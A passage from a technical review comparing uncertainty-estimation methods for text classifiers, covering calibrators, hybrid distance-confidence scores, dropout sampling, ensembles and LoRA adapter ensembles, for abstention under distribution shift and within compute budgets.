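Tuning on in-domain data isn't always this bad. Kamath and colleagues trained one calibrator only on SQuAD, and it raised coverage at 80% accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 7.8 points for a calibrator also trained on shifted data. The features of the SQuAD-only calibrator evidently predict errors in a way that partly carries over to other sources.

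A relationship learned in-domain can reverse outside that domain. Kamath and colleagues added question length and the word overlap between question and passage as features, but this didn't improve results on their validation data. They suspect that a longer SQuAD question offers more clues to the answer, whereas a longer HotpotQA question may join two conditions that the model can't handle together. The same could happen with distance if the most unusual in-domain texts are easy.

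The likelihood-ratio scores in *Know When to Abstain* have a related limitation because they use densities of right and wrong answers estimated from training examples. Those densities change with the mix of test inputs, but the training examples contain no shifted inputs unless someone adds them.

The most direct remedy is to label some shifted inputs, even from a source that differs from the future one, as Kamath and colleagues did with 2,000 questions. By giving each labelled source more or less weight, the operator can estimate a hybrid's selective risk at a shifted share of 5%, 20% or 50% without collecting a new sample for each mix. The operator can then choose the weight on distance that works best across the plausible range of shares, and later narrow that range by estimating the share from unlabelled deployment inputs. The result still depends on how closely the labelled source resembles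 the new one, as the small gains on HotpotQA show.

The threshold needs to be chosen as carefully as the weight. Suppose the system in the original example rejects every shifted comment and every in-domain comment it is unsure about. It abstains on 20% of comments if none are shifted, on 28% if a tenth are, and on 60% if half are. A platform with enough moderators to review 21% of comments would soon have a backlog if a tenth were shifted, and relaxing the threshold to clear the backlog would raise the error rate.

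A fixed threshold can also fail to limit errors. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tests decision systems based on two language models in nine shifted environments, with a limit of 10% on the error rate of accepted decisions. Using an uncertainty score, the systems had average error rates of 6.4% and 4.8%, but they exceeded the limit in 5 of 27 tests with one model and 3 of 27 with the other. A more elaborate monitor exceeded it in 4 and 6 tests, respectively. The paper suggests that one threshold on the top probability doesn't transfer between tasks with very different numbers of options, since a probability of 0.5 means something different with two options than with twenty. An operator who knows which task an input belongs to could set a separate threshold for each task, given enough labelled examples of each.

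## One-pass hybrid scores against ensembles and dropout sampling

The best weight for distance in a hybrid score depends on the mix of inputs, which operators rarely know. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout don't need this weight. They run several versions of a classifier on every input and treat disagreement among the predictions as a sign of uncertainty, which takes much more computation than a hybrid score.

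### What several passes measure

A deep ensemble consists of copies of one model that differ only in the random choices made during training. Monte Carlo dropout gets varied predictions from a single model. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout normally stops after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, so each pass uses a different random subset of the network.

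Both methods produce $T$ sets of class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$ for one input, with average $\bar p$. Three common scores are

$$u_{\text{avg}}=1-\max_c \bar p(c),\qquad u_{\text{var}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_c\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\big(p_t(c)-\bar p(c)\big)^2,\qquad u_{\text{MI}}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $H$ is entropy. The averaged score is softmax response (SR) computed from the average prediction. The last score, which many papers call BALD, is the mutual information from the Bayesian decomposition.

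The table shows three comments and four passes of a toxicity classifier.

| Comment | Probability of toxic, by pass | Averaged | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.97, 0.95, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 0.50, 0.55, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.181 | 0.431 |

A single classifier that behaved like the first pass would give the unfamiliar comment an SR score of 0.05, almost as low as the clear comment's. Averaging raises it to 0.50, the same as the ambiguous comment's. The averaged score can therefore detect both kinds of risky input, without a density estimate or a weight.

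Variance and mutual information are close to zero for the ambiguous comment in this example. With real classifiers, however, disagreement between copies reflects ambiguity as well as unfamiliarity, because each copy puts the decision boundary in a slightly different place and comments near it fall on different sides.

Measuring disagreement fails when all the copies make the same mistake. Five newsgroup classifiers could all assign a soup recipe to the same wrong topic with high confidence, so their disagreement would be close to zero. Dropout may be especially prone to this because all its passes share one set of weights. *ST-LoRA* (2026), a study of image segmentation, describes dropout sampling as overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

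### Early comparisons on text

Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues (2021), in *How Certain is Your Transformer?*, found that dropout sampling helps to detect Transformers' errors. Standard dropout sampling beat softmax response only when every dropout layer was active, so each pass had to run the whole network. They also proposed a version that needs less computation because it applies dropout only in the last layer, so the system computes the embedding once and repeats only the final step.

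With so few units left to vary, it matters which ones stay on. The low-compute version uses a determinantal point process, which is more likely to select sets of units whose outputs aren't strongly correlated. The probability of choosing two units with correlation $\rho$ is proportional to $1-\rho^2$, so a pair with a correlation of 0.1 is about five times as likely to be chosen as one with a correlation of 0.9.

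Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, added a step that also makes the sets differ from one another. The table gives their summed AURC (lower is better) for recognising paraphrases (MRPC), sentiment (SST-2), grammatical sentences (CoLA) and names in news text (CoNLL-2003).

| Score | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA | CoNLL-2003, by token |
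|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dropout, averaged | 14.4 ± 2.1 | 14.0 ± 2.2 | 43.0 ± 6.0 | 6.0 ± 1.0 |
| Full dropout, variance | 14.0 ± 1.2 | 12.9 ± 1.9 | 44.4 ± 4.9 | 6.3 ± 1.7 |
| Full dropout, mutual information | 14.2 ± 1.0 | 13.0 ± 1.9 | 45.1 ± 4.9 | 6.4 ± 1.9 |
| Last-layer dropout, variance | 22.3 ± 7.2 | 16.7 ± 1.4 | 49.8 ± 4.0 | 6.1 ± 0.7 |

The three full-dropout scores perform almost equally well. This suggests that variance and mutual information do reflect ambiguity, since otherwise they should have missed many of the errors that the averaged score detects. The version that uses less compute matches full dropout on the names task but does worse on the other three.

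The 2022 study also combined Mahalanobis distance with spectral normalisation. At each training step, this method divides a layer's weight matrix $W$ by its spectral norm, the most that the matrix can stretch any vector:

$$\tilde W=\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert_2}.$$

Normalisation is meant to make distances between embeddings reflect distances between inputs. It prevents a layer from exaggerating differences, but the layer can still flatten them. For example, if a layer scales one direction by 10 and another by 1, the normalised layer scales them by 1 and 0.1. The original argument for the method covers a whole stack of layers with shortcut connections, whereas text classifiers usually normalise only the penultimate layer.

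Rescaling a trained classifier's embeddings wouldn't change their Mahalanobis distances, because the covariance matrix would rescale with them, so any benefit must come from how the constraint changes what the network learns. Vazhentsev and colleagues reported that the normalised distance was the best score on most of their datasets and that it approached or beat the computationally intensive methods.

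Their 2023 study of HUQ used the same normalisation on more ambiguous tasks. Distance alone often performed worse than softmax response there, so its success in 2022 doesn't carry over to every kind of text.

### What each method costs

| | SR | HUQ with Mahalanobis distance | 20-pass dropout | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Sets of weights in storage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
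| Passes per input | 1 | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Other data to store | None | Class means, covariance matrix, reference scores | None | None |
| Labels for tuning the score | None | Yes | None | None |

A hybrid needs little extra storage. For embeddings of 768 numbers, the covariance matrix has 589,824 entries, about half a percent of ELECTRA's 110 million parameters. The reference set stores two numbers per text, its distance and its confidence. A bigger obstacle can be that the hybrid needs the original training texts, which an operator who got the classifier from someone else may not have.

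A five-model ensemble takes more compute to train and more storage than dropout, but it needs only a quarter as many passes per input as 20-pass dropout. The ensemble therefore uses less compute overall only if the system handles enough inputs to offset the extra training.

In the HUQ study, Vazhentsev and colleagues report an overhead of 400% for an ensemble and less than 5% for HUQ, but in their timings HUQ's overhead was below 5% on only four of the eight datasets. It was 6% or 7% on three others and 19% on 20 Newsgroups, probably because HUQ has to measure the distance to twenty class means on that dataset. Over all eight datasets, HUQ's overhead was about 7%.

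The overhead of an ensemble can matter less than these percentages suggest. One ELECTRA classifier took 78 seconds to process the 29,600 Amazon test reviews, and five took 389 seconds. The extra five minutes on a graphics processor costs little compared with paying people to read even 1% of the reviews. The overhead matters more for large language models, or for a service that must answer immediately on limited hardware.

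### HUQ against an ensemble

In the same study, HUQ beat the ensemble on ParaDetox, 20 Newsgroups and SST-5. On ImplicitHate and the Amazon reviews, only the ensemble clearly beat softmax response. Although HUQ needs only one pass, it was usually the best method or second to the ensemble.

If most errors on ImplicitHate and Amazon come from ambiguity, averaging five classifiers can still improve the confidence estimate near the decision boundary and correct some of the errors. ELECTRA misclassified 29% of texts on ImplicitHate and 26% on Amazon, compared with 3% on ParaDetox, so there were many more errors to correct. If the ensemble's AURC is computed from its averaged predictions, as is usual, part of its advantage may come from better answers rather than better abstention.

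SST-5 doesn't fit this explanation, because it had the lowest accuracy, 59%, and HUQ won there. To separate the two effects, one could use the ensemble's uncertainty to decide when a single model should abstain. AURC would then measure how well each method ranks the same errors.

### A test in several languages

Khallaf and Sharoff compared hybrids with dropout sampling in *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (March 2026). They trained multilingual BERT to distinguish simple from complex text, using five-fold cross-validation on about 6,200 texts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. Texts at B1 or below on the European scale of language proficiency counted as simple, and those at C1 or C2 counted as complex.

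The shifted inputs came from two datasets. The larger one pairs texts from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children, with matching Wikipedia articles in Catalan, English, French, Italian and Spanish. The smaller one, Simplext, contains 334 original and simplified Spanish news texts. The training data contained no Catalan, Italian or Spanish. The average F1 over the two classes fell from 0.83 in-domain to 0.68 on the encyclopedia texts and 0.67 on Simplext.

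Their running times per fold were 1.6 seconds for softmax response, 5.8 for HUQ with Mahalanobis distance and 21.1 for dropout with 20 passes. HUQ took 3.6 times as long as softmax response, a much larger ratio than in the 2023 study, so the two sets of timings probably don't measure the same thing. Local outlier factor, which compares the density around a text with the density around its neighbours, took 1.3 seconds, less than softmax response. Its timing probably left out the pass that computes the embedding.

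On in-domain texts, the choice of score made little difference. When the system abstained on 10% of texts, F1 rose on average by 3.1 percentage points with softmax response, averaged dropout or Mahalanobis distance, and by 3.2 points with HUQ. The spread between folds was often more than a point. An operator could therefore have skipped the 20 passes used for dropout sampling.

Under shift, the scores separated. The table gives the change in F1, in percentage points, when the system abstained on 15% of texts.

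| Test set | SR | Averaged dropout | Mutual information | Mahalanobis | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan encyclopedias | −0.13 | 2.61 | 0.11 | 1.04 | 0.81 |
| English encyclopedias | 2.56 | 4.64 | 2.88 | 1.05 | 1.86 |
| French encyclopedias | 2.15 | 2.85 | 1.92 | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| Spanish encyclopedias | 2.64 | 2.98 | 3.19 | 2.45 | 2.48 |
| Spanish news (Simplext) | −0.16 | 2.78 | 1.81 | −3.13 | −2.28 |

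Averaged dropout beat distance and HUQ on all five sets. HUQ always scored between its two components, so combining them never improved on the better one. The French result is the most reliable, with over 82,000 texts and spreads of about 0.3. The Simplext figures have spreads of 4 to 8 points, so they are weak evidence by themselves.

Distance-based scores sometimes did well at lower abstention rates. On the Spanish encyclopedia texts, abstaining on 5% by local outlier factor raised F1 by 1.70 points, compared with 0.99 for averaged dropout. At 15%, it did worse than averaged dropout. On Simplext, it lowered F1 at both rates.

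Khallaf and Sharoff tested dropout on one type of task, and it isn't reliable on every type. In the medical study by Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, it was the best score for predicting deaths but worse than random for assigning diagnosis codes. The results don't necessarily conflict with the description of dropout as overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, because probabilities that are all too high can still rank predictions roughly by how likely they are to be wrong.

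### Why distance did worst under shift

Distance did worst on the shifted texts, although it should help with unfamiliar inputs. One reason is that each test set came entirely from new sources, so there were no familiar texts to separate from unfamiliar ones.

The classifier got about 34% of the French texts wrong. Among the 15% that Mahalanobis distance rejected, it got 43% wrong, compared with 46% for softmax response and 49% for averaged dropout. Distance was still better than chance at finding errors, but worse than softmax response, which needs no extra computation.

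A mixed test set would probably have favoured distance more, though not necessarily at low abstention rates. If half the texts were in-domain, with an error rate of 18%, and half were French encyclopedia texts, with an error rate of 34%, the overall error rate would be 26%. Rejecting 15% of all texts using a score that separates the halves perfectly, but orders texts at random within each, would lower this to about 24.5%. Using averaged dropout to reject 15% of each half would lower it to about 23%, judging by the error rates among rejected texts in Khallaf and Sharoff's tables. The score that separates the halves does worse because two thirds of the French answers it rejects are right.

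The task may also have made distance less useful. Multilingual BERT's embeddings can reflect a text's topic, language and length as well as its difficulty, so a long technical sentence may lie far from the training data and still be obviously complex. Khallaf and Sharoff found that the classifier's uncertain errors included texts with unusual sentence structures and texts on subjects missing from the training data, such as health and politics, which suggests that unfamiliarity played some part. But they looked only at errors, and the same features could be equally common among uncertain texts that the classifier got right.

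Dropout sampling has an advantage when a text is unusual in a way that doesn't make it harder to classify, because it tests whether the model's label changes between passes. The passes can still agree on the label of such a text, even though its distance from the training data will be large.

F1 makes some of the scores look worse than they were. The classifier had mislabelled 44% of the Catalan texts that softmax response rejected, compared with about 36% of all the Catalan texts. Abstention therefore raised accuracy by over a percentage point, although F1 fell slightly. The classifier recognised only half of the complex Catalan texts, so losing some of its correct "complex" answers could lower the F1 for that class. On Simplext, it had mislabelled about 34% of the texts that distance rejected, close to the overall error rate of 32%. Distance was almost useless there, but not as harmful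 as the 3-point drop in F1 suggests.

### Measures that disagree

Khallaf and Sharoff call Mahalanobis distance the most reliable choice across languages and in-domain measures, but in their abstract they take the shifted tests into account and favour dropout.

They also used Kendall's correlation to check whether the measures rank uncertainty scores similarly. AUROC for errors agreed fairly well with normalised AURC, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.80. But normalised AURC was almost unrelated to the F1 of the most confident predictions in English and Russian (0.03 and 0.04), and the correlation was only about 0.4 in Arabic and Hindi. In English, the correlation between AUROC and F1 after abstaining on 5% of texts was 0.01. A score that ranks errors well over the whole test set may therefore be of little help to a system that can reject only a few texts.

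HUQ's poor calibration in this study doesn't show whether it is useful for abstention. The calibration measures treat one minus the normalised score as the probability of being right. HUQ's scores are combined ranks, so this "confidence" averages about 0.5 regardless of the classifier's accuracy. The classifier was right on about 89% of the English texts, so the gap between average confidence and accuracy is −0.39, the value in the paper. An operator who needs probabilities can convert the ranks with labelled data.

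Some of the reported values are questionable. The ordinary AURC figures are often near 0.9, but even a random ordering should give less than 0.2 because the classifier was right more than 80% of the time. The figures look like areas under an accuracy curve, for which higher is better, yet the paper marks the lowest as best. The appendix also reports that abstaining on 1% of texts captured 58% of errors. This is impossible because the classifier got 18% of texts wrong, so 58% must be the share of rejected texts that were misclassified.

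### Ensembles of adapters

An ensemble of five full copies of a large language model is often impractical. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, so an ensemble can consist of one model and several adapters. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026), this retains much of a full ensemble's accuracy and calibration while using a fraction of the computing resources.

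Using an ensemble of adapters instead of full models mainly reduces training compute and memory use. Five adapters share one set of main weights, but each changes the model's computations, so they still require five passes per input. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) trains five adapters with different random seeds, gets one answer from each and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Sampling several answers from one model takes about as much computation at run time, but varies the choice of words instead of the weights.

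Another approach learns a distribution over the adapter's weights and draws several versions of the adapter from it. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports 1.23 times the training time of an ordinary adapter and almost the same peak memory, compared with about three times the memory for a deep ensemble. The operator can use the average weights with no extra computation, or draw, for example, four versions when they need an uncertainty estimate. The additional passes can therefore be limited to selected inputs.

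Methods that vary a model's predictions with little extra computation can still be poorly calibrated on questions unlike their training data. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares several such methods on Llama 3.1 8B. One of them, C-LoRA, answered 87% of questions correctly on OpenBookQA, the science question set it was trained on, with an average calibration error of 6.5 percentage points. On chemistry questions, its accuracy fell to 46% and its calibration error rose to 26 points. On physics questions, its accuracy was 40% and its calibration error was 30 points.

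Calibration errors of this size rule out a fixed probability threshold, but they don't measure how well the method ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Comparing its risk-coverage curve with that of a distance-confidence hybrid on the same answers would better test its value for abstention. Detection results can't replace this comparison. For example, *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) favours Mahalanobis distances from several layers, but for detecting unfamiliar images.

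### Matching the method to the budget

If nearly all inputs are in-domain, softmax response is a sensible starting point. It needs no extra computation, and Khallaf and Sharoff's results suggest that 20 dropout passes may not improve on it. HUQ is worth testing if the operator has the training data and some labelled validation texts, especially if distance and confidence perform about equally well on those texts, as they do on 20 Newsgroups.

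For shifted inputs that still have a right answer, such as a familiar task in a new language, the evidence favours several passes over one. An operator who can train and store five models could try an ensemble first, since it needs five passes per input instead of the 20 used for dropout. However, Khallaf and Sharoff didn't test ensembles, so their results support dropout more directly. With a classifier the size of BERT, either method is practical for most uses that involve human reviewers.

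A system that may receive out-of-scope inputs should have a distance check even if the budget allows an ensemble, because agreement among classifiers is not evidence that any of their labels applies. The check takes one pass and can be used with any of the other scores. If the system can usually answer unfamiliar inputs correctly, the threshold should be set to reject only those very far from the training data.

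A system can also reserve dropout sampling for doubtful inputs. Suppose a platform can review 10% of its comments. It could score all of them with one pass, run 20 dropout passes on the most doubtful 20%, and send the more uncertain half to moderators. That averages five passes per comment instead of 20. Errors with low one-pass uncertainty would never reach the dropout stage, so the operator should check a labelled sample for errors among the other 80%.
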